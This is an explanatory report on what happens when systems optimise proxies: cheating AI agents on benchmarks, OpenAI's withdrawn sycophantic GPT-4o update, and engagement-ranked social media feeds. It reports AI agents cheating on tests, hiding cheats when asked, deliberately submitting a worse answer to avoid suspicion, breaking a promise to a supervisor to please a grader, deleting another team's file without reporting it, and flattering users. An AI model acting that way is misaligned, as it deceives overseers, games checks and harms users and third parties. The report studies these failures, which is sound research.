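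Kouremetis also tested whether instructions could stop the cheating. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still produced cheated passes, and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the infrastructure. Less cheating raises the honest solve rate only when a model solves a task it would otherwise have cheated on. If the task is beyond the model's ability, it fails instead, which lowers the pass rate but leaves the honest solve rate unchanged.

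The measured rate of cheating can depend as much on how thorough the audit is as on how the models behave. Kouremetis cites two earlier estimates, which found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs from the benchmark Cybench and in 3.4 percent of successful runs. The new figure is 37.1 percent of successful runs, or about 15 percent of all runs. Newer models and different tasks may explain part of the difference, but a developer who subtracted from the score only the cheats found by a light audit could mistake a reversal for decoupling.

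### What a low cheating rate can rule out

In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents cheat. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. The rate was 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) also reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

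Cheating may be becoming rarer, since the two Gemini 4 models cheat less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but models with different names may also differ in size and purpose. If cheating is becoming rarer, the maximum loss of true score to displaced solutions is shrinking too, because s cannot be larger than c. A model that cheats on 0.8 percent of tasks can lose at most 0.8 percentage points this way. A model that cheats on 62.8 percent of tasks could lose much more, or nothing if it cheats only where it would have failed.

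A very low rate is therefore useful evidence against one cause of reversal, at least on tasks like those in the test. It does not show that the model beats its baseline, because H may have fallen too. For example, training that discourages cheating could also make a model give up sooner. To classify a new release, a developer would need the honest solve rates of the old and new models on the same tasks.

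The arithmetic also holds only if a cheat can do no worse than leave a task unsolved. In one of the tracker's scenarios, Faisal reports, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report. A count of solved tasks would leave out the other team's loss, however well the tests worked. A few cheats of this kind could do more damage than many faked test results.

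Cheating rates also depend heavily on the setting. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tools and found exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. In a matched pair of DeepSeek models, the rate was higher after reinforcement learning. A rate of 10 percent would be high in that benchmark but fairly low compared with the worst results in Gray Swan's, so comparing rates from different benchmarks can't show a trend.

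In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) changed how often agents cheated without changing the models, across 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it.

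The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record. Cheating recurred in 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

According to Vaid, agents that rarely cheat when working alone cheat most of the time once they have seen a teammate do it. Seeing the cheat does not make the task harder, so this is a reason to doubt that agents cheat only when they are stuck. If the agents would have solved some of those tasks alone, their cheating replaced real solutions, as in model B. How many it replaced depends on their honest success rate when working alone. A test of single agents would miss most of this cheating, so a company that deploys agents in teams could see a much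 higher rate than a public tracker shows.

Asking the agents whether they cheated is a poor check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

### Models that act on what they think the grader rewards

Whether a model cheats may depend on what it believes about the grader, the automatic process that scores its work. A model that aims to score well with the grader and one that aims to do the task behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished these two aims by changing what the model believed about the grader.

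1. They wrote two sets of artificial documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the same model on each set, so that the copies held opposite beliefs about the grader.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
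4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise. The larger the difference, the more the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards.

Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

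They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training.

| Saved version | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so the margins of error on the differences are roughly 7 and 5 points, and the increase is far too large to be chance. The later version's 87 percent was close to its rate before it read any documents, so breaking the promise was its normal behaviour on this task. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated that behaviour.

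The pattern extended to harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's average tendency to follow the grader over users or developers rose during training. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. Training gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to reward-hack had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

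None of these numbers is a task success rate, so we can't tell from them whether real performance plateaued or fell below baseline. In the promise task, the answer also depends on what counts as the true score. A model that breaks its promise finishes the work, which would raise a measure of completed tasks but lower a measure of honesty.

For ordinary coding, the effect of such sensitivity depends on the grader. Thorough tests give the model a strong incentive to write working software, but if the tests are weak and the model detects this, it may do only what they check, even when it could have solved the whole task. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that added unrelated text-processing code to its program because a hidden grading file in its workspace checked for that code.

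This also makes hidden tests less reliable as a true score. They measure how well the model works when it expects to be graded, which may be better than how it works for a user who never checks. A model may even lower its score to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

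## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged feelings it should have questioned. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Users had liked it in testing, but it is unclear whether it served them better or worse than the version it replaced, because there is no hidden test for advice about a marriage or a business plan, as there is for a coding agent's work.

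### What OpenAI changed and what its tests found

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

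OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, including an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

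Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an invented example of how that can happen, the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback scores them 0.4 and 0.8. Two changes each move a fifth of the total weight from the primary signal to user feedback. The honest answer still scores higher after either change alone (0.64 to 0.56), but the flattering answer scores higher after both (0.62 to 0.58), so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

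Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of prompts to test the model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new version while the rest kept the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

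Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI writes that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. The developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

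### A proxy, a weak baseline and no true score

The proxy was user approval. OpenAI used it as part of the reward in training and, through ratings and return visits, in deciding to release the update. The baseline is the late-March GPT-4o release that the update replaced. The case lacks a true score, such as a measure of whether people who asked for advice made better decisions afterwards.

The baseline was itself too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this of "the last couple of" updates, which included the late-March version. OpenAI restored that version anyway, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

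Even the rise in approval may not have lasted. The A/B testers liked the update, but OpenAI's most vocal users complained as soon as everyone had it. People who complain in public are not a random sample, so their complaints do not prove that average approval fell. People may also enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

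### Three readings of the same days

The case for a reversal is based on answers that endorsed harmful behaviour. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes ChatGPT reassuring people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

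Answers like these are worse than no answer, but they show a fall only if the late-March version would have handled the same prompts better, and it may not have. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal actions. On average, the models endorsed the action in 47 percent of the responses that took a clear side. A collection of shocking answers can't show whether the April update made such endorsements more common.

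Under the decoupling reading, answers became more pleasing but no less useful. The offline evaluations support this for tasks such as coding, where someone who wanted a working formula probably lost nothing. It is much less convincing when users wanted an opinion on their ideas, because praise is useful only if the model withholds it from bad ones.

Suppose 30 of 100 business plans are good. One chatbot praises 27 of the good plans and 21 of the bad ones, so a praised plan has a 56 percent chance of being good. A more flattering chatbot praises all 30 good plans and 63 of the bad ones, so the chance falls to 32 percent, barely above the 30 percent for a plan picked at random. Users may enjoy the second chatbot more, but they learn almost nothing from its praise. Factual accuracy may also suffer. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a Nature paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher whose title states that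 training models to be warm "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy".

On the third reading, the update seriously harmed a few users but not most. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. But these crises occurred over a much longer period than the few days the update was live, and the restored version was the default for part of that time, so the count can't be used to compare the two versions.

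A/B tests are poorly suited to finding such losses. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised a rate like that by half, a test would need about 112,000 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Someone would also have to look for the signs, and in April 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

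If the update helped some users and harmed others, the result would still need one of the four verdicts, and the verdict would depend on how heavily the harms are weighted. If 999 of every 1,000 users gain one point and the other loses 500, the average rises, but if that user loses 2,000, it falls. More data would not determine how much weight a hospital stay should get relative to a pleasant conversation.

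The mixture fits the evidence best, although the loss may have affected anyone who wanted a candid opinion, not just a few vulnerable people.

### Later measurements of sycophancy

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, a score of 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paid users. The comparison uses the latest version of GPT-4o, not the one OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward, so that score is a proxy too.

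An outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), found the same direction of change but a less favourable level. In the chat interface, GPT-5 pushed back more often than GPT-4o and was less sycophantic, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The audit also compared results obtained through the API, the interface for programmers, with those of an earlier test. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same two months apart, but GPT-5's balance of good and bad behaviour had reversed. A model's name therefore doesn't fully identify what an earlier test measured, and scores for later versions of GPT-4o can't stand in for those of the April version.

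Different tests can also rank the same models differently. *Syco-bench* measures four things:

- whether a model sides with the user against a friend;
- whether it shifts its position to match the user's;
- whether it favours an idea because the user had it;
- whether it plays along with delusions.

Results on the four are only weakly related, so an update could make a model worse on one and better on another. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also points out that phrasing the same input as a question or an assertion changes the measured level substantially, and that researchers typically use AI judges that nobody has checked against human perception.

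### What sycophantic answers do to people

A sycophancy score measures the model's answers, but the missing true score would measure how those answers affect the people who read them. Cheng and colleagues measured both approval and effects on judgement in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Half used a chatbot that affirmed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others used one that disapproved.

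People who talked to the affirming chatbot felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return. The two other experiments found larger effects on judgement, using invented dilemmas based on Reddit posts in which most readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

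Approval rose and judgement worsened, which looks like a reversal, but the baseline is a chatbot that disapproves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because people often took "neutral" answers as approval. Nobody had established who was at fault in the conflicts from participants' own lives, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had little to apologise for.

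Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the comparison with no chatbot. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after the same time with one prompted to make them feel confident in their leaning. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, it should widen the gap between the decisions of people who lean opposite ways.

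Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62 percent supported the user's leaning. Even so, the chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations and made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the gap would widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supportive considerations rose to 77 percent and the gap barely narrowed.

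| Chatbot | Baseline | Users' approval | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming (Cheng and colleagues) | disapproving chatbot | higher | surer of being right, less willing to repair |
| Ordinary (Conlon and Schwardmann) | no chatbot | not comparable | gap narrower by 0.22, better accuracy |
| More sycophantic (Conlon and Schwardmann) | ordinary chatbot | slightly lower | gap wider by about 0.18 |
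| More sycophantic (Conlon and Schwardmann) | no chatbot | not comparable | no significant change in the gap |

The third row is the closest match to April 2025, when OpenAI made an already sycophantic chatbot more sycophantic. The extra sycophancy removed most of the ordinary chatbot's benefit but did no measurable harm compared with using no chatbot. However, a narrower gap is not always an improvement, because many of the 30 decisions have no right answer.

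Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also differs from OpenAI's case because participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, while OpenAI's A/B testers had preferred the update. OpenAI had trained its model partly on what users liked, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann instructed theirs to be encouraging, so their experiment did not reproduce the rise in the proxy. People may also prefer agreement to disapproval, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, without wanting more agreement than chatbots already give. Short conversations about small sums can't show what months of validation do to someone with delusions, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity is at stake.

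These experiments make it plausible that the April update gave worse advice than its predecessor, but unlikely that it made most people's decisions worse than they would have been without a chatbot. Neither experiment tested the withdrawn model, so its actual effect is still unknown. OpenAI could have learned more by keeping a comparison group on the old version and following both groups for longer.

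### Promised changes and what followed

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating false information as fact) as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- Expert spot checks would count for more in the final decision.
- Sycophancy tests would become part of the checks before release, alongside better offline evaluations and A/B tests.
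- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

It had already said that it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

OpenAI did begin measuring sycophancy, and the GPT-5 system card includes results. In October 2025, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further evaluations, including one for emotional reliance, and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

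Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models available in September 2026. Every model offered more support than opposition to the user's leaning, and the average balance between the two had shown no significant trend since 2024. This result is compatible with the improvement that OpenAI reported, because it does not isolate OpenAI's models and it measures the balance of arguments in a first reply.

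The promise to block launches is the hardest to check from outside. Published scores show that OpenAI measures sycophancy, but not that a bad score would stop an update that users liked. The commercial pressure remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Daily return was one of the measures on which the withdrawn update had done best.

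## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies earn most of their revenue from advertising, as ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains, so they want users to come back every day, stay on the platform and see or click ads. Their algorithms therefore rank posts by how likely each user is to engage with them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Engagement is the proxy for the true score, which is what users value in the feed.

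Outsiders can study feeds more easily than the ChatGPT update because an unoptimised version often exists alongside the ranked one. This is the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. It provides a baseline, and the same person can judge both feeds on the same day.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in February 2023. Through an online work platform, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter several times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, while an overlay kept the person from reading them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts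 that person followed.

Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, with the two feeds mixed in random order. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds. The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take it up to four times, which gave 1,730 usable responses.

For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it (yes, indifferent or no). They also rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, and how strongly they felt each of those emotions themselves. For political tweets, they also said which way the tweet leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. The group averages below come from Milli and colleagues' supplement, and the last column is in standard deviations.

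| Measure | Chronological | Ranked | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants such tweets, all topics (−1 to 1) | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 |
| Wants such tweets, political only (−1 to 1) | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 |
| Reader's anger | 0.306 | 0.412 | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.941 | 1.030 | +0.12 |
| Author's anger | 0.352 | 0.545 | +0.47 |
| Tweets hostile to the author's opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
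| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.108 | −0.147 | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | 0.060 | 0.074 | +0.08 |

All these effects are statistically significant. The gain in wanted tweets is tiny, equivalent to about two tweets in 100 moving from "indifferent" to "yes", with a 95 percent interval, calculated from its p-value, of roughly 0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations. The loss on political tweets is equivalent to six or seven in 100 moving from "yes" to "indifferent", with an interval of about −0.31 to −0.05. The overall gain presumably came from non-political tweets.

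The ranked political tweets made readers angrier, and readers also wanted them less. The second finding matters because anger alone would be a doubtful measure of harm, since people may want to read about things that anger them.

The audit did not measure engagement, so the evidence that ranking raised the proxy comes from Twitter's own experiments, in which people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Together, the results show an improvement if the true score covers all tweets and a reversal if it covers only political ones. Even where the true score improved, it may have peaked higher and then declined, which the audit could not detect because it compared only two feeds. A ranking with less weight on engagement might have pleased users more than either feed.

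Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed and left readers happier. This can't show that users would prefer such a feed, because the tweets were chosen using their own ratings. The feed was also less even-handed than these results suggest, because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much hostility towards the other side as the ranked feed.

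### One feed, several verdicts

Reactions to single tweets may not last. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,965 active American users of X for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Participants were paid to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About 1,200 had previously used the chronological feed and about 3,760 the ranked one.

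Among people who had been using X's chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 82 percent used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who stayed. Life satisfaction did not change significantly, and neither did an index of partisanship and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. But opinions on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations.

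Whether the ranked feed shows a plateau or a fall below baseline therefore depends on which outcome is measured. The intervals for the two null results below are estimated from the published p-values.

| True score | Ranked feed compared with chronological | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting such tweets, all topics (Milli and colleagues) | 0.06 higher | improvement |
| Wanting such tweets, political only (Milli and colleagues) | 0.18 lower | reversal |
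| Feeling about the other side after a tweet (Milli and colleagues) | 0.17 colder | reversal |
| Life satisfaction (Gauthier and colleagues) | 0.03 lower (from 0.10 lower to 0.04 higher) | decoupling, if a loss of 0.1 is negligible |
| Partisanship and polarisation (Gauthier and colleagues) | no change (−0.04 to 0.03) | decoupling |
| Policy views (Gauthier and colleagues) | 0.12 more conservative | none without a political judgement |

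Milli and colleagues found that people felt colder towards the other side after single tweets, while Gauthier and colleagues found no change in polarisation over seven weeks. These findings are compatible, because tweets can worsen people's feelings for a moment without changing them weeks later. Affective polarisation is also slow to change, so seven weeks may be too short to see an effect.

### Switching the ranking off

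For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active, so the ranking had been raising the proxy. Attitudes and polarisation, measured between two weeks and three months after the start, did not detectably change. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, attitudes also did not change when researchers reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded people.

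Users of the chronological feeds saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook. The ranked feeds therefore did better than the chronological baseline at limiting exposure to untrustworthy content. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* objects that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the experiment, Facebook's ranked feed therefore showed users less untrustworthy content than it normally would have.

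Ranking can affect political views even when switching it off produces a null result. Gauthier and colleagues found that policy views changed among X users who switched the ranking on, but not among those who switched it off. If the effect were fully reversible, switching the ranking off would have moved views about 0.12 standard deviations in a liberal direction. The estimate was 0.02 in the conservative direction, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal of that size.

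The asymmetry probably arises because people who tried the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and people keep following such accounts when they turn the ranking off. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The asymmetry remained after adjustment for age, education and other recorded differences, but Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out that people who choose a chronological feed react differently for reasons the survey did not measure.

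Years of recommendations have shaped which accounts a long-time user of the ranked feed follows, and the chronological feed shows posts from those accounts. That feed is therefore not a baseline from before optimisation, and comparing the two feeds can miss lasting benefits as well as lasting harms.

### Replacing one ranking with another

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users over ten days of the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and a browser extension moved them up or down the feed without removing any. Northeastern University reports that people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people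 who saw more felt about 2 points cooler. Feeds can evidently affect polarisation within days. X's own ranking may have had no measurable effect because it changed the amount of hostile content less than this experiment did.

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky around the same election. William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 users a chronological feed, a feed ranked by predicted engagement, or one that limited toxic posts and very frequent posters. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent afterwards. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share significantly more. Unless they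 spent more time reading, the proxy, engagement, did not rise, so this is neither decoupling nor reversal. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

The longest of these experiments suggests that the true scores can conflict. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gave 9,386 people either the platforms' default rankings or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. One alternative added news from credible sources, and another favoured constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. The table combines the results for all five alternatives.

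| Outcome | Alternatives compared with default ranking |
|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | 0.027 standard deviations lower |
| Users' reported experience of the platforms | 0.038 standard deviations worse |
| Time on Facebook | 0.37 minutes a day less |
| Time on Reddit | 0.20 minutes a day less |
| Time on X | 0.32 minutes a day more |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence | no significant change |

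The default rankings did worse than the alternatives on polarisation but better on users' experience, though the trade-off varied between alternatives. Adding news lowered polarisation by 0.044 but worsened experience by 0.068. Favouring constructive posts and demoting toxic ones lowered polarisation by almost as much, 0.042, with no significant decline in experience.

The polarisation result is weak evidence by itself, because Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, which makes the result more believable. A commentary on the project, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the earlier experiments with Meta found nothing because they tested different changes to the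 feed.

The extra time people spent on X is surprising, because if X's ranking maximised time spent, any alternative would reduce it. X may favour other kinds of engagement, or it may be poor at predicting what keeps people there. Either way, its ranking had not raised this proxy, time spent, as high as it could go.

### Four candidates for the true score

Stated preference has the advantage of asking users about the posts the algorithm chose. Researchers don't have to decide what is good for users, who can reject posts that hold their attention but that they regret reading. But their answers may reflect how they want to appear. Milli and colleagues' third feed also suggests that people who are shown the posts they say they want may hear less from their opponents.

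The best argument for measuring well-being is that a user can want every post and still be worse off for the hours spent reading. Well-being reflects lost sleep, lost time with friends and anything else a survey about posts leaves out. But many other things affect it too, so a real effect of the feed may be too small to detect. The experiment on X and the one across three platforms both found no significant change in well-being.

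The case for retention draws on a long tradition in economics of trusting what people do over what they say. Returning month after month takes more effort than ticking "yes" on a survey. Retention is also harder to inflate than clicks, because a misleading headline can attract a click but drive the visitor away. Experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention, so the two measures need not conflict. But people also return out of habit, and platforms already choose algorithms partly by retention, so it is better treated as a slower proxy than as an independent true score.

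Social effects matter because a feed could satisfy every user and still damage public life. Users can accept a feed's harms to themselves, but they can't accept them on behalf of the people they come to despise or the country they vote in. People disagree about which effects count as damage. Some see a conservative shift in opinion as a harm while others see it as a benefit, and Stray and colleagues note that conflict is a basic feature of democracy.

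Stated preference is the best of the four measures for judging whether a feed serves its user, because it is specific to the posts and the company does not primarily optimise for it. Social effects have to be judged separately.

### What one user's switch leaves out

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people at most on platforms with millions of others, or, in Meta's case, a small share of its users. They show what happens when one person's feed changes and everyone else's stays the same. Write V(own, others) for how much a user values the feed, given the type of feed that the user has and the type that everyone else has. The experiments measure

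V(ranked, ranked) − V(chronological, ranked).

The effect of ranking the whole platform is

V(ranked, ranked) − V(chronological, chronological).

The difference between them is V(chronological, ranked) − V(chronological, chronological), which is how ranking everyone else's feed affects one user. This effect can change the verdict, as in this invented example.

| User's own feed | Everyone else's feed | Posts the user values, per 100 |
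|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Ranked | 52 |
| Chronological | Ranked | 50 |
| Chronological | Chronological | 55 |

An experiment comparing ranked and chronological feeds would find that ranking adds 2 valued posts per user. But ranking the whole platform has left every user with 3 fewer, which is a reversal. Journalists, politicians and other frequent posters have learned to write what the algorithm promotes, and their posts also reach people with chronological feeds. Users in both groups lose 5 valued posts as a result, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the loss. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate more precise, but the loss would still be missing from it.

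The missing effect could also be positive if ranking encourages people to write better posts. Stray and colleagues expect their alternatives to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopts them, because creators would adapt and less polarised users would share less polarising content. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study the feedback between a ranking algorithm and its users' behaviour, but the results depend on the model's assumptions about how people respond. To measure the effect, a platform would have to change the feeds of entire communities whose members mostly read one another, and compare them with unchanged communities. Researchers with a browser extension can't do that, because the people who write the posts are still writing for users whose feeds haven't changed.

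## What separates the cases that flatten from those that fall

This table sorts the cases described so far, leaving out comparisons in which the proxy did not rise. "Untrained" means before the optimisation in question.

| Case | Proxy | Instrument for the true score | Baseline | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, epidemic, insulin, chat and tomato-watering tasks | flawed reward | intended reward, or a larger reward model | base policy | reversal | high |
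| Maths answers under the two weakest AI judges | judge's acceptance | answer key | untrained model | reversal | high |
| Reward for answer tags | use of tags | last number in the answer | untrained model | reversal | high, though the size is uncertain |
| Maths prompts with a loophole | reward | success without the loophole | untrained model | reversal | high, though the starting score is missing |
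| One program for graphics processors | claimed speed-up | running time | original code | reversal | high for that program only |
| CoastRunners boat | game points | OpenAI's description | human players | reversal | medium |
| Answers and programs that people acted on | automatic reward | correctness minus evaluators' errors | starting model | reversal | medium |
| Political tweets in the ranked feed | engagement | users' stated wishes | chronological feed | reversal | medium |
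| Contract reviewer, missing tax clauses | judge's pass rate | developer's account | earlier prompt | reversal | medium |
| Affirming chatbot | users' ratings | willingness to repair a relationship | disapproving chatbot | reversal | low, because no neutral chatbot |
| Chat answers against one reward model | reward model | "gold" reward model | starting model | past-peak decline at least | high |
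| Reddit summaries | reward model | paid labellers | starting model | past-peak decline, probably reversal | medium |
| Competition maths without debate | judge's reward | answer key | untrained model | past-peak decline | medium |
| Self-judged school maths | model's own acceptance | answer key | untrained model | decoupling | high |
| Maths answers under the strongest judge | judge's acceptance | answer key | untrained model | decoupling | medium |
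| Text version of the boat race | visible reward | hidden reward | untrained model | decoupling | medium |
| Polarisation under ranked feeds | engagement | survey index | chronological feed | decoupling | medium |
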